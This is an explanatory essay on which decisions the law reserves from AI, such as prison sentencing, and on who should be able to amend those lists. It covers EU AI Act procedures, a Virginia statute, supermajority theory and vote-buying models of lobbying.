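# Who should be able to change the list of decisions forbidden to AI: supermajorities, referendums and citizens' assemblies

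## What are reserved decisions, and who can change the list now?

A reserved decision is a kind of decision that the law forbids leaving to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, the law might forbid AI systems to sentence a person to prison. A judge could then still read an AI summary of the case file, and perhaps a program's estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend, but the judge must decide the sentence. A jurisdiction's reserved list is the set of all reserved decisions in force there, whether they are in one statute or several.

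Such lists are new, and the first versions are unlikely to last. Legislators add entries when a use of AI alarms the public. They may want to remove entries when the systems improve, or when the courts have a backlog of cases and too few judges. An amendment rule sets out who may make these changes and by what vote. It can allow changes by an ordinary majority in the legislature, require a larger majority, or require several bodies to agree in turn. It can also put the question to voters, or involve a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lottery to hear evidence, deliberate and vote. Nearly all the laws now in force leave changes to ordinary legislation.

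### Telling a reserved decision from its neighbours

Two other kinds of rule are easy to confuse with a reserved decision, but under either one an AI system could still send someone to prison. A safety rule sets standards that the system must meet. The vendor of sentencing software, for example, would have to test its accuracy and document its training data before selling it to courts. A duty of human review lets the system decide, but gives the person affected the right to have a human reconsider the case.

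In practice, it is hard to separate decisions reserved for humans from decisions that only need human review. A judge who signs several hundred machine-drafted sentences a week has arguably decided very little. What a statute forbids therefore depends heavily on small words, especially "solely".

The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law of 2016. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that this is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. But its exceptions are so wide that Article 22 is better described as a default with a duty of human review than as a reserved list with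 one very broad entry. It allows solely automated decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must include the chance to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

The GDPR also does not cover the prison example, because a separate directive of the same year governs the work of criminal-justice authorities. That directive forbids solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless EU or national law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. For imprisonment, EU data-protection law therefore leaves much of the power to change the rule to national parliaments, each of which could authorise such decisions with an ordinary statute.

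Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists prohibited AI practices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands, shows bans on manipulative systems, certain kinds of social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions, among others. Most of these entries do not reserve a decision for anyone. One test is whether a human is supposed to do the thing instead. A ban on AI sentencing would pass, because a judge would still have to sentence offenders, but the ban on scraping faces does not, because nobody has to build such a database.

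Two narrow provisions of Article 5 do pass that check, at least in part. One bans AI predictions of whether a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it allows AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts. The other covers police use of live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places. It forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person if they are based solely on the system's output.

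For sentencing, the AI Act classes a tool that helps a judge interpret the facts and apply the law as "high-risk", which subjects it to safety rules and human oversight but does not ban it. According to the Act's preamble, AI should not replace the judge's decision-making power, but preambles guide interpretation and do not create prohibitions.

A Virginia statute of 2025, House Bill 1642, comes much closer. It assigns decisions on pre-trial detention, prosecution, sentencing and parole to the judicial officer or other person legally responsible for them, and it forbids making any of them without the involvement of a human decision-maker. Recommendations from AI tools remain lawful, subject to challenge. Of the laws described here, this one most clearly reserves the decision to imprison, although "involvement" is a weak word and a court may have to decide how much is enough. The Virginia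 legislature passed the statute as an ordinary bill and could repeal it the same way.

More lists may follow. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommended an AI Bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. The committee had heard evidence that AI profiling of prisoners disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Because a UK parliament cannot bind its successors, a later one could shorten such a list by simple majority. None of these rules has constitutional rank, but Greece, Switzerland and California have taken up AI at that level.

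### How the EU changes its two lists

The AI Act contains two lists with different amendment rules. Article 5 lists the prohibitions. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including law enforcement and the administration of justice. Annex III is not a reserved list, since a system on it remains lawful if it meets the safety rules, but its amendment rule is relevant because a legislature could easily copy it for a reserved list.

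Only full legislation can change Article 5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each amend the proposal and negotiate until they agree on a common text. Parliament normally approves it by a majority of the votes cast. The Council needs a "qualified majority" of at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The steps are the same for adding a prohibition and removing one.

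Annex III can change by a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts alone under powers that the legislators have lent to it. It works like this:

1. The Commission checks the legal conditions. It may add a use only within one of the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least equal to that of the uses already there. It may remove a use only if the system no longer poses significant risks and if the removal does not lower the overall level of protection.
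2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Either of them can then block the act by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The current wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

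Parliament or the Council can also revoke the whole delegation at any time. Otherwise it runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

A proposal to change Article 5 fails if either Parliament or the Council does not act, whereas a delegated act becomes law unless one of them objects. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, however many vote. The Council needs a qualified majority to object. A company that wanted its product removed from Annex III would therefore have to persuade only the Commission, as long as neither Parliament nor the Council objected. The removal would still have to meet the legal conditions in step 1, which a court can enforce. But if the ban on AI prison sentences were in a list with this amendment rule, the Commission could lift it without any vote in Parliament.

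### The yearly review

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether either list needs amending and to send its findings, which are not binding, to Parliament and the Council. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the full schedule, under which the eight area headings of Annex III are reviewed less often, by August 2028 and every four years after that.

The first of these reviews, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission set two conditions for reopening Article 5: a practice outside the current list must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU law must not already cover it. Both conditions concern additions to the list. The Act specifies when a use may be removed from Annex III, but the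 Commission set no equivalent conditions for removing a prohibition, so the review is much better suited to finding missing bans than obsolete ones.

The evidence came from three sources. Most member states in the relevant working group saw no need to change Article 5, largely because the prohibitions had applied only since February 2025 and enforcement had not begun. A public consultation in the summer of 2025 drew 547 responses. Slightly more than a tenth of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and most did not ask to remove any existing ones. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the result may overstate satisfaction. Officials also reviewed 3,791 incidents in a database that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles mainly from media reports. They judged about 30 per cent worth closer study, and about two thirds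 of those were relevant to Article 5.

Article 5 did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or fake sexual images of real people without their consent, because the existing bans on manipulation apply only to systems that manipulate a person into harmful behaviour. The European Commission called this a potential regulatory gap that it would analyse further, but legislators had already agreed to close it.

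### The amendment of 2026

Article 5 changed in 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. In March 2026 Parliament adopted its position, which included a ban on "nudifier" systems, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved the package on 29 June and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December.

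Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the push for the ban to Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the package through Parliament as its rapporteur. Agence Europe ties the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The yearly review seems to have had little effect on the timing compared with McNamara and the scandal, since the Commission published it 13 days after the deal.

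Full legislation can be quick, and in this case it took less than eight months from proposal to signature. The procedure for Annex III is meant to be faster, but its first review produced only a list of uses to monitor. Political will mattered more than the number of steps, at least for a ban that hardly anyone wanted to oppose in public. An attempt to let AI impose prison sentences, or to stop it from doing so, would presumably meet more resistance.

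The package also shows a weakness of amending the list through ordinary legislation: legislators can bundle changes to the list with other measures. The same regulation that added the prohibitions postponed the safety rules for Annex III uses, including AI tools that assist judges, from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems already on the market and meant for public authorities have until August 2030. Members who wanted the prohibitions but disliked the delay had a single final vote on both. This may be why abstentions rose from 23 to 174, though such a mixed package allows other explanations. An amendment rule could require a separate vote on each entry of the reserved list, but the EU's does not.

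The new entries are not reserved decisions either, because the law is not meant to have a human produce these images in the machine's place. The 2026 amendment is relevant here because it shows the procedure for changing the list.

### A resolution without legal force

On 12 November 2026 Parliament came closer to addressing reserved decisions when it adopted a resolution on AI in the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the members held that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. They also saw good uses for AI, such as helping to evaluate and simplify legislation.

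The resolution is non-binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes. It added nothing to Article 5, so an official who let a program take a political decision would not breach that article. For the resolution to have legal effect, the Commission would have to propose a law and the Council would have to agree to it. The vote is evidence that a majority in one of the EU's two legislative chambers supports the principle, but principles are easy to vote for when no particular decision is at stake.

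### Why some decisions might need a human

One obvious reason to reserve decisions for humans is that AI systems make mistakes, but that reason weakens as the systems improve. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue for a "non-delegable core" of public decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable AI becomes. They reason that governing consists partly in being accountable for what one decides. A decision that exercises the state's authority over someone therefore needs a person who can answer for it, however good the AI's output is. They leave open whether AI could match human judgment, because their argument does not depend on it.

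Applied to prison, the claim is that a sentence no human decided on is defective even if a wise judge would have given the same one. The claim depends on whether someone must be accountable for each individual decision. An opponent can reply that the legislature that adopted the sentencing system would answer for it at the next election, as legislatures already do for mandatory minimum sentences. A defender can say that even under a mandatory minimum, a judge is present, establishes that the law applies, and owes the defendant reasons. The defender's reply seems fairly strong for prison but weaker for, say, a parking fine.

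Engin and colleagues also dispute that having a human formally present is enough for accountability, so a judge who signs whatever the machine drafts would not meet their standard.

The disagreement matters for amendment rules because it determines what counts as a reason to remove an entry. A good trial showing that AI prison sentences are fairer and more consistent would be a strong argument for lifting a ban based on error rates, but irrelevant to a ban based on accountability. Even someone who accepts the non-delegable core still needs a procedure for deciding what belongs in it.

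### Three tests and two mistakes

The first thing to ask of any amendment rule is whether it gives the decision to a body with the right to make it. This is legitimacy, and it differs from whether people accept the decision, since even a popular decree can come from someone with no right to issue it. Surveys measure acceptance. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people in the United States about 100 uses and treatments of AI, such as letting it determine criminal sentences. Each person rated 12. Five perceived qualities, including reduced accountability, predicted the ratings very accurately. This suggests that ordinary people share some of the worry behind the non-delegable core, but it doesn't establish who has the right to draw up the list.

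The next test is whether the deciding body can resist capture, meaning lasting control by an interest it is supposed to judge impartially. The committee that keeps the reserved list would be captured if its members, its expertise and its members' next jobs came from companies that sell sentencing software, even if those companies never bribed or contacted members about individual decisions.

Lobbying, which is more ordinary, is an attempt to sway a particular decision by argument, money or pressure. It need not amount to capture, and some of it is useful, since developers know things about their systems that legislators do not. The third test is how far lobbying by AI developers can move the outcome under a given rule. Unequal turnout is one warning sign. By the European Commission's count, 150 of the 409 organisations that answered its 2025 consultation were companies and 56 were civil society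 groups. These figures do not show that anyone got their way (most respondents wanted no prohibition removed), but they suggest who has staff to spare for consultations.

A rule can do well on one test and badly on another. A panel of retired judges might be very hard to lobby but have little claim to decide for everybody else.

The tests are based on two mistakes that will sometimes happen under any amendment rule. The first is keeping a ban that should go. If AI sentencing had become fairer than human sentencing and the accountability objection had been answered, every year of delay would mean people in prison for longer than they deserve because a judge was tired or prejudiced. Engin and colleagues insist on a human core, but they accept that a state can also fail the public by declining to use a capable system. The second mistake is lifting a ban that should stay. People then go to prison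 because of decisions by a system that nobody can properly question, and the courts may lose the staff and habits they would need to resume sentencing themselves.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. If removing the ban on AI prison sentences requires a two-thirds vote, the ban is less likely to be removed by mistake, but also more likely to stay when it should go. How well this works depends partly on whether those who vote against removal do so for good reasons.

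## Why require more than a simple majority?

Suppose that 60 members of a 100-seat legislature vote to lift the ban on AI deciding prison sentences and 40 vote to keep it. A simple majority rule would lift the ban, but it stays if lifting it takes two-thirds. Whoever designs the amendment rule should explain to the 60 members why the other 40 can block them.

### The case for simple majority

The best-known formal argument comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

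- The rule always gives one definite result, whatever the votes. A tie counts as a result.
- Only the number of votes matters, so a party leader's vote counts the same as a newcomer's. This is anonymity.
- The two options stand on an equal footing. If every member switched sides, the result would switch too. This is neutrality.
- If the vote is tied and one member moves towards lifting the ban, the ban goes. This is positive responsiveness.

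The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the totals are equal, the result must be a tie, because switching everyone's vote would leave the totals unchanged but, by neutrality, reverse any win. Positive responsiveness then means that a side wins if it gains one more supporter, and keeps winning as more people join it.

A two-thirds rule for lifting the ban breaks only neutrality, because 60 votes are enough to keep the ban but not to lift it. Real legislatures already depart slightly from neutrality, since a tied vote normally leaves the law as it was. In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, the law professor Michael Rappaport accepts that such rules aren't neutral, but replies that this only means they need a justification. People who know that they overeat may sensibly put obstacles between themselves and the fridge, although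 this treats eating and not eating unequally. His reply seems correct. May proved which rule follows from neutrality, but someone who thinks of sentencing by a human as a right may not want a neutral rule.

Another argument starts from self-interest. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which rule a person would choose if they did not know what proposals were coming and wanted to lose as rarely as possible. A person loses when a proposal they oppose passes or one they support fails. Rae answered that they would choose simple majority, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that no other rule does as well.

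Suppose each member of a committee of five is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. If a proposal needs three votes to pass, a member ends up on the losing side about 31% of the time. This rises to 37.5% when four votes are needed and 47% when the vote must be unanimous. Higher thresholds protect members from some changes they oppose, but more often block changes they favour.

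In *Choosing How to Choose*, the economists Barbera and Jackson (2000) prove that simple majority maximises the expected number of people who get their way, whether or not the odds of each person favouring change are even. The proof takes one step. In every vote, simple majority gives the larger group what it wants, so no other rule can satisfy more people.

The argument depends on the assumption that the stakes are equal. It counts an unwanted change and a blocked change as equally bad, and it counts every voter's loss the same. If an unwanted change were twice as bad as a blocked one, the same arithmetic would give a threshold of two-thirds. The assumption looks doubtful for prison sentences, where most voters will never be defendants and a few people bear nearly all the consequences.

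### What a higher threshold might buy

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock denied that one half is special as a voting threshold. They distinguished two costs that you should expect from any collective decision. External costs are those that other people's actions impose on you. Decision-making costs are those of taking part, including the time spent bargaining.

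Raising the required share of votes lowers external costs, because it makes it harder for others to impose a decision on you without your consent. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that only unanimity removes these costs completely. But a higher threshold also raises decision-making costs, because bargaining gets harder, especially near unanimity, where every holdout can demand concessions. They concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that if only these costs mattered, dictatorship would be the best rule. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it will differ from one subject to another. A wrong decision about who goes to prison, or how, can take years from the losers' lives, so on this theory it should need more votes than a decision about parking permits, where the losers suffer little.

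A weakness of Buchanan and Tullock's theory is that it mostly covers harm from action, not inaction. If human judges are handing down longer sentences than a good AI system would, the 40 members who block reform also harm other people, and a higher threshold makes that harm more likely. The theory therefore supports a high threshold for lifting the ban only if wrongly lifting it is worse than wrongly keeping it.

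A separate argument concerns stability. May's theorem covers two options, but a legislature revising its reserved list may have several: keep the ban, allow AI to impose sentences of under a year, or allow it to impose all sentences. Imagine three equal blocs:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | Keep the ban | Short sentences only | All sentences |
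| Gradualists | Short sentences only | All sentences | Keep the ban |
| Egalitarians | All sentences | Keep the ban | Short sentences only |

The egalitarians most dislike the middle option, letting AI decide only short sentences, because it creates two kinds of justice. Two of the three blocs therefore prefer keeping the ban to letting AI decide short sentences, two prefer letting it decide short sentences to letting it decide all sentences, and two prefer letting it decide all sentences to keeping the ban. Whatever the law is, a majority wants to replace it. This is called a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described such cases.

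Requiring more than two-thirds would stop this cycle, but with four options a cycle can survive any threshold up to three-quarters. In *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, MacIver (2017) explains why no fixed supermajority prevents cycles in general. With N options, voters' preferences can be arranged so that each option loses to another with 1 − 1/N of the vote against it. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) gives the same bound and traces it to work from the 1960s and 1970s.

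In a 1988 paper, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found conditions under which 64% is enough, however many options there are. Each voter must have an ideal policy and prefer options closer to it, and the voters' ideals must cluster around a single centre and thin out away from it. If policies differ along n dimensions, the required share is then at most 1 − (n/(n+1))ⁿ. This limit is one half for one dimension and five-ninths for two, and it rises towards 63.2% as dimensions are added. Their 1991 paper, *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gives conditions under which no rival can beat the average voter's favourite outcome at 64%.

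The theorem does fairly little for the reserved list. A vote on whether to keep or lift one ban cannot cycle, because there are only two options. If the dispute is only about how much sentencing to hand over, and everyone prefers options nearer their own, simple majority is already stable because the options lie along one dimension. The theorem matters for disputes with more than one dimension, but some of those will split a country into two hostile camps, which violates the condition about clustering. A 64% rule also protects laws some way from the centre of opinion, as long as 64% of voters can't agree on a particular replacement.

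Rappaport and another law professor, John McGinnis, make the more ambitious claim that supermajorities produce better entrenched rules. McGinnis argues in *A pragmatic defense of originalism* that a bad entrenched rule does lasting damage, and that simple majorities are prone to enact bad ones because they entrench divisive rules that embitter the losers, race to entrench their own programme before the other party can entrench its own, and assume that present trends will continue. A supermajority requirement is supposed to filter out such rules, since reaching a supermajority normally takes votes from more than one party.

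The filter seems useful against partisanship, but it is less obvious how it helps with forecasting, which is the bigger worry for AI. Two-thirds of a legislature can share a mistaken belief about what AI systems will be like in ten years, and the filter doesn't stop mistakes that both parties make. Bloom and Tebbe (2015) raise a related doubt in *Countersupermajoritarianism*, their review of McGinnis and Rappaport's book. The book relies partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a large group of fairly competent, independent voters will probably pick the correct one of two options. Bloom and Tebbe reply that political choices often have more than two options and no plainly correct one. They add that the theorem supports only decisions by large groups, and that this support may or may not extend to supermajorities.

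A supermajority can conceal narrow votes. The US Constitution needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states, but each state's delegates could approve it by a simple majority, and New York's did so by 30 to 27.

### Unequal votes and bound successors

Under a two-thirds rule, each vote to keep the ban weighs as much as two votes to lift it. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* that democracies should presume citizens' judgements are of equal merit, and that a rule that systematically favours some judgements fails to treat citizens with equal respect. One of her examples is a 2005 referendum in British Columbia on a new electoral system designed by a citizens' assembly. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

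Rappaport would answer that everyone still has one vote, so the rule favours an option rather than any particular person. That argument is more convincing when nobody can guess who will want to lift the ban, because a two-thirds rule then burdens everyone alike. It is weaker if one party has campaigned for automated courts for years, because everybody then knows whose votes will count for less.

Schwartzberg also has a practical objection, which is that a supermajority threshold protects any minority that is large enough, including a powerful one, and not just the vulnerable minorities its defenders cite. US senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by refusing to end debate, against civil rights laws. She admits that simple majorities can be cruel too. In 2008, 52.3% of California's voters took away the right of same-sex couples to marry. She proposes procedures in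 which simple majorities decide slowly, after deliberation. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, objects that these delays also favour the status quo, so she has accepted the bias she criticises. His objection is fair, although a majority that persists will eventually get its way under her procedures and may never get it under a two-thirds rule.

She also allows an exception for decisions where a bias has a moral or epistemic justification, such as jury verdicts. A rule that ten of twelve jurors must agree to convict is meant to favour the defendant. This exception seems harder to extend to the ban on AI prison sentences, even though the ban also concerns people facing the state's power to punish. A verdict affects one defendant, whom the bias plainly favours. It is much less clear that the ban favours defendants, because that depends on whether the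 human judge or the machine would treat them better.

Another objection, from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, concerns earlier voters constraining later ones. Waldron (2006), who opposes letting judges strike down statutes, starts from a society with working democratic institutions, whose members care about rights but disagree about what they are. In that society, the voters who want to lift the ban in 2040 may care about liberty as much as the voters who imposed it in 2027 and simply disagree with them, yet the earlier voters have set the rules to favor their own view. The objection holds even though the earlier vote was democratic. As González-Ricoy (2013) recounts Waldron's point in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, a people could vote for an undemocratic policy without making that policy democratic.

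The usual defence of requiring more than a simple majority is precommitment. In the Odyssey, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He limits his later choices to get what he really wants. Similarly, a legislature might limit its own later choices because it can foresee moments when it will choose badly.

Some of the pressures to lift a ban on AI prison sentences are easy to foresee. Courts will have backlogs, and a finance ministry will notice that software costs less than judges. A legislature that thinks accountability requires a human judge, however accurate the machine, has good reason to distrust decisions it would make under such pressure. It makes sense for that legislature to commit itself in advance, because a backlog doesn't weaken the argument for accountability.

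A supermajority requirement makes much less sense if the ban exists because AI systems make mistakes. Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do to him, but a legislature in 2027 does not know how well AI systems will judge cases in 2040. The later legislature will know, and the requirement would make it harder to act on that better evidence. A threshold above 60% would block a 60% vote to lift the ban whether the vote resulted from a budget crisis or an excellent trial of the AI system.

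Another objection is that Ulysses bound himself, whereas a legislature mostly binds other people. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, argues that both sides in this debate wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If Rothwell is right, the objection is not fatal, but whoever imposes the constraint still needs a reason that the people bound by it could take seriously.

### Who chooses the threshold?

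The people who vote on the amendment rule itself will have their own interests in mind. Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if a society using it would not vote to replace it. In their model, members choose the rule before they know what they will think of the next proposal, but each knows roughly how likely they are to favour change.

Simple majority can fail this test. Take a legislature of ten, a mirror image of one of the paper's examples. Six cautious members each have a 1% chance of supporting any proposal to shorten the reserved list, and four bold members each have a 99% chance. A simple majority is six votes. A cautious member might reason as follows:

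1. If a proposal has exactly six supporters, they are almost certainly the four bold members and two of the six cautious ones. My chance of being one of those two is about a third, so I would probably want the proposal to fail.
2. If it has seven supporters, three of them are probably cautious. My chance of being among them is just over a half, so I would want it to pass.
3. The best threshold for me is therefore seven.

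All six cautious members vote to raise the threshold from six to seven, which takes only six votes. The new rule lasts because the four bold members can't get the seven votes needed to lower it. In the paper's own version, the bold members have the majority and would lower the threshold to four. The four cautious members could then raise it again.

Members demand supermajorities when they expect to be more cautious than their colleagues, not merely when they are cautious. If all ten members had a 1% chance of supporting change, they would all choose simple majority, because each would most likely be on the larger side. So a party that proposes a two-thirds rule for the reserved list may be acting out of prudence, but it may equally expect to be outvoted.

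The model assumes that members decide independently, which they would not do under party discipline, and that both kinds of loss matter equally. Its practical lesson, that the rule for changing the threshold matters as much as the threshold, probably holds without those assumptions. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve local school bonds, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. In 2000 they cut it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour. Likewise, if Virginia's legislature added a clause to its sentencing statute requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal, a later majority could presumably repeal the clause and then the ban. The clause would bind later majorities only if it were in the state constitution.

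Barbera and Jackson find that many societies can keep simple majority for ordinary decisions if changing that rule requires a two-thirds majority. Even that requirement fails if opinion is too lopsided. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 members, just over two-thirds, want a lower threshold.

### When a bare majority passed the ban

Suppose that 51 members voted for the ban and 49 against, and that the 51 added a clause requiring 67 votes to lift it. McGinnis and Rappaport claim that entrenched rules tend to be good because a supermajority had to approve them. No supermajority approved this one, so their argument counts against the clause. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) draw that conclusion themselves in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, where they presume that an entrenched rule is desirable only if it passed by the same supermajority that its repeal requires. Otherwise, the legislature may just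 be protecting its preferences from its successors.

The precommitment argument is also weak here. Ulysses wanted to be tied up, but 49 of these 100 members did not want to be bound, so it is hard to call the result self-restraint. Waldron's objection to binding later voters is strongest in this case, because the later majority may be larger than the one that bound it.

The arguments from stability are stronger, because they do not depend on how the law came about. If the ban went on and off the list whenever a few seats changed hands, courts would have to keep hiring judges and letting them go. Gilbert, a law professor, argues that nearly all laws should be slightly entrenched, because bare majority rule can harm a society even when its voters are rational. The best degree of entrenchment depends, among other things, on how much harm legal instability does and who controls the agenda. This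 reasoning might justify requiring 55 votes to lift a ban that passed with 51. Requiring 67 would need much more justification, such as evidence that wrongly lifting the ban is far worse than wrongly keeping it.

A legislature that wanted to follow the principle of symmetry could let a simple majority lift any ban that had passed with less than two-thirds of the vote, and require two-thirds to lift the rest. It would first have to decide whether to count abstentions and absent members. When the European Parliament gave final approval to the package with the new AI prohibitions in June 2026, the 423 votes in favour were 88% of those cast for or against, 65% if abstentions count, and 59% of all 720 seats. The prohibitions would have earned two-thirds protection only by the first measure.

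## How do voting thresholds change the price of lobbying?

Suppose 40 members of a 100-seat chamber want to lift the ban on AI prison sentences. A company that sells sentencing software must win over 11 more members if lifting the ban takes a simple majority, and 27 more if it takes two-thirds. Now suppose there is no ban yet and 70 members want to add one. To stop them, the company must persuade 20 of the 70 to switch sides if adding a ban takes a simple majority, but only four if it takes two-thirds.

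| Votes needed | Members to win over to lift a ban that 40 want to lift | Members to turn to block a ban that 70 want to add |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 11 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 11 |
| 67 | 27 | 4 |

The two numbers in every row add up to 31. Unless a legislature sets separate thresholds for adding and removing bans, each vote it adds to the threshold to protect existing bans also makes new bans easier to block.

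A head count is a crude measure because some members are harder to persuade than others. The company would start with the easiest, so the 27th member probably costs much more to persuade than the 11th. The count also leaves out anyone lobbying on the other side.

### When both sides can pay

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rival vote buyers who move in turn. The side that wants change makes its offers first. Its opponent sees them and then gets a last chance to win members back. Payment can be a bribe, campaign money or a promise of jobs in a member's district, as long as one can put a dollar value on it.

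Suppose the software company moves first, and a civil-liberties group would pay up to $1 million to keep the ban. In the simplest version of the model, members have no view of their own. They vote for whichever side offers more, and a tie goes to the later offer. Under simple majority, the company can then reason as follows:

1. If I pay only 51 members, the group has to win back just one of them, and it can offer that one the whole $1 million. Since I don't know which one it will choose, I have to pay all 51 of them $1 million each, or $51 million.
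2. If I pay 60, the group has to win back ten and can offer each $100,000. Matching that for all 60 costs me $6 million.
3. If I pay all 100, the group has to win back 50 and can offer each only $20,000. That costs me $2 million.

In general, if the company pays m members and the change needs q votes, the group must win back m − q + 1 of those members to block it. The company must therefore spend m/(m − q + 1) times the most that the group would spend. This fraction shrinks as m grows, so the cheapest plan is to pay all n members of the chamber, which costs n/(n − q + 1) times the group's maximum.

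| Votes needed out of 100 | What the company must pay, as a multiple of the group's limit |
|---|---|
| 51 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 2.4 |
| 67 | 2.9 |
| 75 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 |

Raising the voting threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds increases the price of lobbying by a little under half, much less than one would expect from the head count. The increase becomes large enough to deter lobbyists only when the threshold is close to unanimity.

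When members have their own preferences about the vote, paying all of them is not always cheapest. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) showed how the best number of members to pay depends on those preferences, and that one of the original paper's conditions was wrong. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder accepted the error but replied that the condition holds if the winning side leaves at least one member of its coalition unpaid.

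Members' opinions can also matter far more than the threshold alone. Suppose 40 members will vote to lift the ban whatever anyone offers, 30 will vote to keep it, and 30 are open to offers. Under simple majority, the company needs 11 of those 30, and the same formula gives a multiple of 30/(30 − 11 + 1), or 1.5. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs 27 of them, and the multiple is 30/4, or 7.5. If four more members firmly supported the ban, no sum of money would be enough. A supermajority requirement therefore protects a ban best when a solid minority already sincerely supports it, because the civil-liberties group doesn't have to pay for those votes.

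### Adding a second chamber

*Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) extends the vote-buying model to legislatures with more than one chamber. The company has to pay in both chambers, because both must vote to lift the ban. The group can spend its whole $1 million in whichever chamber looks cheaper, since winning back enough members in either one saves the ban. The company must therefore make each chamber too expensive for the group's full budget, so the multiples for the two chambers are added together. If each chamber has 100 seats, the company pays 4 times the group's limit under simple majority, and about 5.9 times if both chambers require two-thirds. A president with a veto counts as a chamber with one member and adds 1 to the multiple.

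By this calculation, adding a second chamber while keeping a simple majority doubles the price of lobbying, whereas moving a single chamber from a simple majority to two-thirds raises it by less than half.

Myerson and Diermeier mainly studied how chambers organise themselves. They show that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to create its own obstacles, because lobbyists give more of their money to the chamber that is harder to win. Members who campaign for a supermajority rule may sincerely want to protect defendants, but the rule would also make their own votes more valuable to lobbyists.

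### Who pays to defend the ban?

All these figures are multiples of what the other side would spend. If nobody would spend anything to keep the ban, the company's price, at 2.9 times that amount, is also zero.

A vendor that wants AI to decide prison sentences knows roughly what a contract with the courts is worth. The people who would benefit from a human judge are mostly future defendants, who don't yet know they will be defendants and tend to have little money. Judges, public defenders and bar associations might pay to defend the ban on their behalf. Under a simple majority rule, they would have to value the ban at more than half of what lifting it is worth to the vendor. Under a two-thirds rule, they would have to value it at more than about a third, which makes the ban easier to defend, though someone would still have to organise the effort.

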